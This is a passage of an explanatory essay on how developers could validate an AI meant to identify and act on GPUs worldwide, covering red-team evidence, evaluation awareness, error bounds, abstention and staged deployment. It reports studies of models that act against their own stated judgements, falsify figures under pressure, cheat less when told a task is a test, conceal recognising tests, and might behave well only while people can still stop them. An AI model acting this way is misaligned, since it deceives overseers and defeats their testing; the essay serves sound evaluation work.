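*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of this evidence. Suppose the team's method fools a flawed AI 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. The method then fails 10% of the time against a flawed AI and 90% of the time against a sound one, so one failure divides the odds that the AI is flawed by 9. If the method instead fools sound AIs 85% of the time, one failure divides those odds by only 1.5.

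The developers could measure the first of these rates by training an AI with a deliberate flaw, such as recognising GPUs by their coolers, and letting the team attack it. Kaur also warns against counting each attempt as a separate trial. A team that makes 100 attempts and learns from each has run one trial, and has to start afresh to run a second.

### Comparing verdicts with choices

An AI may label a device correctly when asked but still treat it wrongly during a task. To check for this, developers can ask the AI in one session whether a hospital server is a target. In a second session, they can give it a simulated task in which it is one device short of its quota and only that server is left. In a third, they can repeat the task without the quota to see whether the quota affected what the AI did.

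*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this design for moral choices. In one scenario, a hospital administrator called Dana has to report the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that funds her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

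The model's actions contradicted its own judgements in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Three of the five models tested showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Two of the five had started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model, but only one of them had the gap, so developers would need to repeat the test whenever they change the later stages of training.

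To find the cause, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, altered the activations of three open models to push each model's stated verdict on a forbidden action towards "block". At the standard strength, this shifted the model's preference for the action only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration aimed at the action itself. Training an AI to give better verdicts about GPUs may therefore do little to improve how it acts.

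A model's promise to follow rules is also weak evidence that it will. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

Simulated tasks can also show how the AI weighs different errors. Suppose the developers tell it that a false positive is 100 times as bad as a miss, and that asking a person is half as bad as a miss. It should then leave a device alone if the probability that it is a target is below 50%, ask if the probability is between 50% and 99.5%, and act only above that. If it acts on devices that it considers 90% likely to be targets, it is treating a false positive as at most five times as bad as a miss.

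In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out such weights from models' choices in medical diagnosis. All the models they tested struggled to describe the weights that explained their own decisions, and to adopt different weights when instructed. Anyone who writes "a false positive is 100 times worse" in the instruction therefore also needs to check that the AI's choices reflect it.

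### When the AI recognises a test

These comparisons assume that the AI would behave the same way outside the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

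Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar cases from real use. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed what the test measured, but in 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

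Developers cannot rely on the AI to mention that it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Probes and two other ways of reading the model's activations could not reliably predict when the "§" would appear.

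How much this matters for recent models is unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not publish how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Evidence from an older model is somewhat reassuring. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors when researchers suppressed its awareness of tests.

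More realistic tests help, but Anthropic does not consider them sufficient, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The GPU task is especially hard to make realistic, because an order to act on every GPU in the world sounds like a test even when it is genuine. An AI that is careless in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake might therefore be careless in the real task too. To test whether the AI recognises hardware, developers can avoid simulation by giving it real work, such as checking a company's inventory of accelerators. They still need simulation to test what it does with targets, and they should run each task with and without a line saying it is a test.

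### What a test without errors proves

If the AI makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. An AI with an error rate of p gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. No errors in 3,000 cases therefore gives a bound of about one in 1,000, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million error-free cases. An error rate of one in a million would still produce about 9,900 false positives among the 9.9 billion other devices.

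The developers need separate tests for false positives and false negatives, because 3 million correct answers about routers provide no evidence about missed GPUs. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 3,000 of the test devices are games consoles, and the test finds no errors among them, the upper bound on the error rate for consoles is one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

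Copies of one design are not independent cases. Kaur's correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. Suppose the developers choose 3,000 designs and test 1,000 copies of each. If the AI gives the same answer for every copy of a design, ρ is 1 and the 3 million cases count as only 3,000. For hardware already on sale, it makes more sense to test every design the developers can obtain than to test more copies.

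The rule assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the real ones, so it gives no bound for hardware unlike the test set. An AI that misses every optical chip can get a perfect score on a test without optical chips, whether the test has 300 cases or 3 million. If optical chips later make up a tenth of all accelerators, the AI will miss at least a tenth of its targets.

Tests may not reveal every kind of failure. A classic estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 20 kinds each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on this chance that developers can check after every test, stopping once it is low enough. An ordinary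 bound would be unreliable here, because developers who keep checking can stop when the bound happens to be low. The method can also use test cases from a different source, but only if developers know how that source differs from real use, which nobody knows for chips that do not exist yet.

### Leaving unfamiliar devices alone

When the AI refers a device to a person, it declines to answer, which researchers call abstaining. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that when new cases can differ from the training data in any way, no method can guarantee accurate answers unless it makes assumptions about the difference or is allowed to abstain.

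Most systems abstain when their confidence is low, but this often fails on unfamiliar cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested abstaining classifiers on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. The classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" as the data moved further from what they had learned. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in models for satellite images. The benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of answers disappeared as image quality worsened, and abstaining reduced the accuracy of the most overconfident models.

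Confidence may also fail to reflect missing evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini was only slightly less confident after researchers removed two thirds of a video's frames. The paper cites better results from Heng and Soh, who also considered how far a case was from the training data. Similarly, an AI looking for GPUs should refer any device that matches no design in its test set, however confident it is.

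The developers have to report how often the AI abstains as well as how often it is wrong, because an AI that refers every device to people never makes a mistake. If it referred 0.1% of the 10 billion devices, people would have 10 million to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 830,000 hours, although one answer could often apply to every device of the same design.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

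The developers should decide what counts as failure before they see any results, or they will be tempted to excuse whatever goes wrong. Kaur recommends registering the criteria publicly. For GPUs, they might look like this:

| Test | What counts as failure (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Known designs on which all the engineers agree | Any design misclassified |
| Held-out families and later product years | Any harmless design included, or more than 5% of targets missed, in the worst group |
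| Devices designed to be misjudged | Any harmless device included |
| Borderline devices | Any action without asking a person |
| Simulated tasks | Any action against the AI's own verdict, or a clear change in behaviour when told it is a test |

The second criterion uses the worst group because an average can be high even when one group fails badly. Platte and colleagues trained one network configuration repeatedly and found that it easily passed a test based on its average score, even though the weakest 5% of the trained networks did far worse than guessing. They therefore decide whether to use a system based on the score that 95% of its trained copies exceed.

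If the AI fails, the developers will correct it and then need new test devices for the next attempt. If they reuse the old ones, they may keep adjusting the AI until it happens to pass. If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes.

### An action that happens only once

People can validate a method by trial and error if they can use it repeatedly and correct what goes wrong. An irreversible action against every GPU in the world could happen only once, and people would see any mistakes only after the damage was done. Rehearsals would not solve this problem, because they would not include the full variety of hardware or its owners' reactions.

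Dividing the task into stages would change this. The AI could first list the devices it intends to act on, without touching them. In the example at the start, 9% of the list is wrong, so inspectors who checked 100 random entries would expect to find nine mistakes. Their chance of finding none would be about one in 13,000. This sample also avoids the problem of unfamiliar hardware, because it comes from the devices the AI would act on.

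Targets missing from the list are much harder to find than devices listed by mistake. Only about one in 99,000 of the devices left off the list is a target, so inspectors would have to check nearly 300,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

The AI could then act in stages on 100 devices, 10,000 and a million, with inspections after each stage. If it made no mistakes in a million actions, the expected number of errors in the next 100 million would be at most about 300, provided it takes devices from the list in random order. If it starts with the easiest devices, the early results are a poor guide to the rest.

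Reversible action would make each mistake less harmful and easier to correct. If the AI only switched machines off, the owner of a wrongly included server could appeal and get it running again. The appeals would also provide new labels, but someone would have to check each appeal because owners of real targets would appeal too. Some harm would remain, since a hospital may not be able to manage without its records for even an hour.

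Both approaches take time, which owners could use to hide or redesign their devices. Owners could also undo a reversible action. Whoever gives the instruction has to weigh the extra false negatives that would result against the false positives that inspections and appeals would prevent.

Testing in stages works best for catching honest mistakes, such as confusing a router with an accelerator. It is less reliable if the AI behaves well only while people can still stop it, because none of the earlier stages would reproduce a situation where they can't.
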